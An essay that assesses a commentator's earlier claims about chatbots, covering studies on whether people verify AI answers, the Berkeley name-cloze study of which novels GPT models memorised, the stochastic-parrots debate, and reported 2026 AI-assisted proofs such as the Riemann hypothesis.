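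People who checked with another AI tended to get more answers right, while people who checked with ordinary web search did not, which is also not what Rogers would have expected. An older experiment cited by Yazan and colleagues is more favourable to him. In that 2024 work, Kim and colleagues asked people medical questions and let them look elsewhere for help. Those with access to an AI checked less and gave less accurate answers than those without it.

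The research also helps explain why so many warnings from reporters had made so little difference, the question that prompted the essay. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings have weak and mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily medical students took its diagnostic advice. Such a warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help people identify the wrong ones. People did better when researchers described the kinds of questions a system tends to get wrong.

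### Is "mostly right" good enough?

Rogers feared that people would settle for chatbots that were right most of the time, until someone missed a flight or started a fire by following bad instructions for a light switch. He ended the essay by citing William Clifford, an English mathematician who argued in 1877 that people have a duty to investigate what they believe.

In *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford describes a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe. He reminds himself that it has survived many voyages, puts his doubts aside and sends it to sea full of emigrants. It sinks. Clifford blames him for their deaths even though he sincerely believed the ship was sound, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

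The comparison fits chatbots more closely than Rogers showed. Like the shipowner, a user who has had many good answers may be tempted by that record to ignore a specific reason for doubt. On Clifford's view, a user who ignores it does wrong even if the answer turns out to be right.

Taken literally, this is too demanding, since nobody has time to investigate every answer. Clifford accepted that people must sometimes act on probabilities and that no one can test more than a fraction of what humanity knows, but he wrote that a man who says he is too busy to study a question "should have no time to believe." A good record is some evidence, and it is probably enough for a question about Madonna's age, but not for a drug dose, where a mistake could be serious and the correct figure is easy to look up.

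William James wrote a famous reply to Clifford's essay, "The Will to Believe", which Bivona calls "thoughtfully critical" in *On W. K. Clifford and 'The Ethics of Belief,' 11 April 1876*. James defended believing without sufficient evidence in certain cases that evidence cannot settle, such as religion. His defense does not cover someone who could have checked the departure time with the airline.

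Clifford worried less about any single false belief than about people losing "the habit of testing things". Rogers has a similar fear about chatbots, but experiments lasting a few minutes cannot show whether years of chatbot use would have that effect. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Experience may have made the frequent users more careful, or they may have been more sceptical to begin with.

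## What do the models know, and was he right that they are not intelligent?

In late May 2023, Rogers wrote about ChatGPT's "secret reading list". OpenAI would not reveal which books it had used to train its models, so David Bamman's group at the University of California, Berkeley tried to infer them from the models' answers. In *ChatGPT is basically a Gen X’er who stopped reading in 12th grade*, Diamond quotes Rogers's description of how the researchers quizzed GPT-4 "as if it were a high-school English student" and gave it a score for each book.

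Chang and colleagues at Berkeley took short passages of fiction that each contained only one name, that of a character, removed the name, and asked the model to supply it. They called this a name cloze. In a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, heavy rain has softened the land, and someone and his family go to the farm with seed yams, hoes and machetes to begin planting. GPT-4 correctly supplied the missing name, Okonkwo.

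Someone who doesn't know the book has almost no chance of answering correctly. One of the researchers tried the test using only the passages and got every answer wrong. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the collection, would be right 0.6% of the time.

A book's score is the share of 100 randomly chosen passages for which the model gives the right name. GPT-4 named the character in 30 of the 100 passages from *Things Fall Apart*, so its score for that book was 30%. The researchers tested 571 works of fiction, with results like these:

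| Book | GPT-4 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | 98% | 82% |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 76% | 43% |
| *1984* | 57% | 30% |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 51% | 20% |
| *Fifty Shades of Grey* | 49% | 16% |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 43% | 17% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 27% | 13% |
| *Beloved* | 9% | 4% |
| *Trainspotting* | 8% | 2% |

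The scores fall quickly after the first few famous titles. ChatGPT got only two of 100 names right for *Trainspotting*, a book Diamond joked it had evidently read. In *ChatGPT's secret reading list*, an issue of Insider's technology newsletter, Siu (2023) introduced Rogers's essay as being about the 50 books used to train ChatGPT. That goes further than the evidence, because Chang and colleagues say nobody outside OpenAI can establish whether a given book was in the training text. A model could also have learned a good deal about a novel from quotations and study guides. And a model that recognised Wonderland could score well by answering "Alice" every time, without having stored the passages word for word.

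### A nerd's library

Of the 20 highest-scoring books still in copyright, 12 were science fiction or fantasy. GPT-4 averaged 23.5% on the science fiction and fantasy in the sample and 24.4% on classics published before 1923. Horror came next at 5.4%. Bestsellers averaged 3.3%, though some did well (*The Da Vinci Code* scored 26%). GPT-4 averaged 2.0% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain, and 1.7% on novels by Black authors.

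Chang and colleagues suspected that popularity on the web explained much of this. They took ten-word strings from each book and counted how many web pages contained them. Google returned an average of 3,074 results for strings from the first *Harry Potter* book and 41 for strings from *A Game of Thrones*. Books with more results tended to have higher name cloze scores, with a rank correlation of 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.) The copyrighted passages appeared on sites such as Goodreads, where readers post favourite quotations, and in study aids for students. The models may therefore have scored well on science fiction because people often quote it online, rather than because of any choice by OpenAI.

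According to Siu, Rogers concluded that the emphasis on science fiction makes ChatGPT "a nerd", and he examined how this affects its frame of reference. That is a reasonable guess, but the Berkeley study offers only limited support for it. When the models got a name wrong, they were several times as likely to give one associated with a book they had memorised as with one they had not, so the famous books do influence answers about other books. Chang and colleagues did not test whether they also affect the values or opinions in a chatbot's answers, and said any discussion of this could only be speculative.

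They did show that memorisation can make a model look more perceptive than it is. GPT-4 read 250-word passages and estimated when each book was first published. Its average error was 0.6 years for the 10% of books it knew best and 14.5 years for the 10% it knew least. A scholar might date a passage from its vocabulary or a mention of an aeroplane, but GPT-4 may have recognised *Pride and Prejudice* and recalled the date.

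The researchers also asked how much time passes in each passage, which a model can't answer by recalling a fact about the book. GPT-4 seemed to do better on the books it knew best, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they compared the best-known fifth of the books with the least-known fifth.

Later work found memorisation on a much larger scale. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed in *Extracting books from production language models* that commercial models from four companies could reproduce long stretches of copyrighted books. One model produced nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel, although most attempts yielded no more than a tenth of a book. This is stronger evidence of memorisation than the name cloze, because knowing a novel's characters isn't enough to write out the whole book nearly word for word.

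### Likely sentences and parrots

Models that can recite novels may do nothing more than recite. Rogers suggested something close to this in both of his February 2023 essays, where he claimed that chatbots are not intelligent. In the con-artist essay for Business Insider, he repeated a warning from AI researchers that language models are "stochastic parrots" and another from DeepMind that a likely sentence need not be correct. He then wrote, "These chatbots, in other words, are not actually intelligent."

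The conclusion doesn't follow from DeepMind's point, which is about reliability. A pocket calculator rarely gets a sum wrong, but few people would call it intelligent, and a brilliant historian may be bad at remembering dates. "Intelligent" can also refer either to what a system can do or to whether it understands what it is doing, and someone could accept that a chatbot has the ability while denying that it understands anything.

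DeepMind's point explains why a model invents things, but it does not set a limit on what a model can do. If the text so far is "348 × 27 =", the most likely continuation is 9,396, which is also the correct one, and a model that has never seen this problem has to calculate in some way to predict it. Developers now also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, and reward the correct ones. That makes correct answers more likely, at least on problems of that kind. A likely sentence can still be false, but how often depends on the training.

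The parrot argument is about understanding. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in 2021 by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, argues that learning which words go together does nothing to connect the word "yam" to a yam, and that the model has no intent to communicate. The model produces text that resembles what people write. Readers find meaning in it because, until recently, fluent prose always came from a person who meant something by it.

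Rogers explained "stochastic parrots" differently, as programs likely to "squawk things that are wrong, stupid, or offensive". He was complaining about errors, but the original argument was about meaning. A program could be right every time and still be a stochastic parrot, because it would not know what it was talking about.

Critics reply that text contains a lot of information about the world, and that a model may have to represent some of it to predict the text well. With enough descriptions of farming, a model trained only on text might represent how planting depends on rain. Whether that would count as knowing what "rain" means depends partly on how "meaning" is defined. Many current models also learn from images, so the premise that they are trained only on words is out of date.

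Margaret Mitchell, one of the original authors, has since restated what the phrase was for. In *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot* (2026), she writes that people commonly make the mistake of concluding that a fluent model must be intelligent, because they associate fluent language with intelligence. She is right that this is a bad inference, and Rogers's essays are largely about people making it. But her point shows only that fluency is poor evidence of intelligence, and there may be better evidence.

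### What the models have done since

By late 2026 there was much better evidence, most strikingly from mathematics. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models proposed proofs and a program called Lean checked each step. The system solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

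Lean is a programming language for writing proofs as code. Its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from what came before, so it rejects a model's false arguments, however many there are and however plausible they seem. This deals with DeepMind's problem by adding the test of correctness that a language model lacks. It doesn't explain where the good arguments come from, because the checker doesn't write proofs.

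In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They proved that, in the equations, a smoothly moving fluid can develop a point where it flows infinitely fast. Lean, a program that checks proofs, verified the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that another model took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean.

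The agents relied heavily on the work of two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had worked out how to build such a flow from an infinite series of well-behaved layers. In the mathematicians' version, the force driving the fluid stopped being smooth once they combined the layers, and the agents found a way around that. Credit is also in dispute, because Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working with AI on closely related problems, appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from his unpublished work.

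In August 2026, Anthropic described an attempt by an unreleased version of its model Claude at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. The conjecture concerns a function whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, control how far the count of primes can stray from a simple estimate. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the conjecture places all the zeros that matter on a single line. Claude failed to settle it, but proved that at least 67.2% of those zeros lie on the line. The best previous result was 41.6%.

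On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Lean can't check whether a theorem states the problem mathematicians care about, so volunteers compared Alpöge's theorem with a version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. The two matched exactly, and several independent checkers then accepted the proof.

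Alpöge did much of the thinking. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to pay. Forshaw's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) reports that the institute's president told the BBC the rules dated from a "pre-AI era".

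The models can't have produced these results from memory, because no proofs had been published. They did draw on earlier human work, as mathematicians do. If intelligence means being able to solve hard problems that nobody has solved before, the best models of late 2026 are intelligent, and Rogers's claim is false of them. His claim was easier to defend when he made it, about the first versions of Bard and Bing.

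### Does ability settle understanding?

Rogers was probably wrong that the models are not intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by calculating huge numbers of positions, and few people thought it understood the game as he did. Language models work very differently, but the case shows that expert results don't settle whether a system understands what it is doing. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI doesn't think or reason like a human and how researchers could measure its abilities better.

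Some critics think the proofs themselves are lacking. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* argues that people should be able to share a proof, follow it and gain insight from it. By that standard the Riemann proof falls short for now. Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the proof would run to about 60,000 pages and that Alpöge released no paper explaining it. Mathematicians have good reason to want an explanation, but the theorem is still proved without one, and the lack of one is weak evidence about what Claude understands. Alpöge has said that his first figure, more than 250,000 pages, was a joke and that most of the proof is probably unnecessary, so a shorter version may be possible.

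Yascha Mounk, a political scientist, thinks the parrot argument is mostly a slogan. *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* criticises mainstream outlets for three kinds of "AI denialism", including the parrot argument. Mounk gives a New Yorker essay by Jia Tolentino as an extreme example, and he does not mention Rogers. He accepts that chatbots work by prediction, but says this doesn't make their abilities disappear. He argues that a program that does in seconds what took skilled people weeks will change the world however it works. Human thought may also rest on recognising patterns, he says, so a language model that picks chess moves because they fit past games is more like Kasparov than Deep Blue was.

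Mounk's point about ability is right, and the results of 2026 support it. His comparison with the brain is weaker. He says himself that nobody is close to understanding how the human mind works, so it is hard to know how much it resembles a chatbot. That ignorance is also a problem for anyone who is sure that chatbots understand nothing, including Rogers, whose evidence was mostly that they made mistakes.

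The standard for intelligence may also keep changing. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) describes a fellow researcher who told him, less than a week after the proof, that AI can't be truly creative because it has never come up with a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. The demand isn't silly, because asking good questions is part of mathematics, but a model could one day meet it without settling the argument about understanding.

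Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the phrase "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, so she would object to the terms of the whole debate. That may be a good reason to ask about particular systems and tasks, where even Mounk and Rogers sometimes agree. Mounk warns against asking a chatbot to track down a half-remembered quotation, because if it can't find the real one it will make up a perfect fake.
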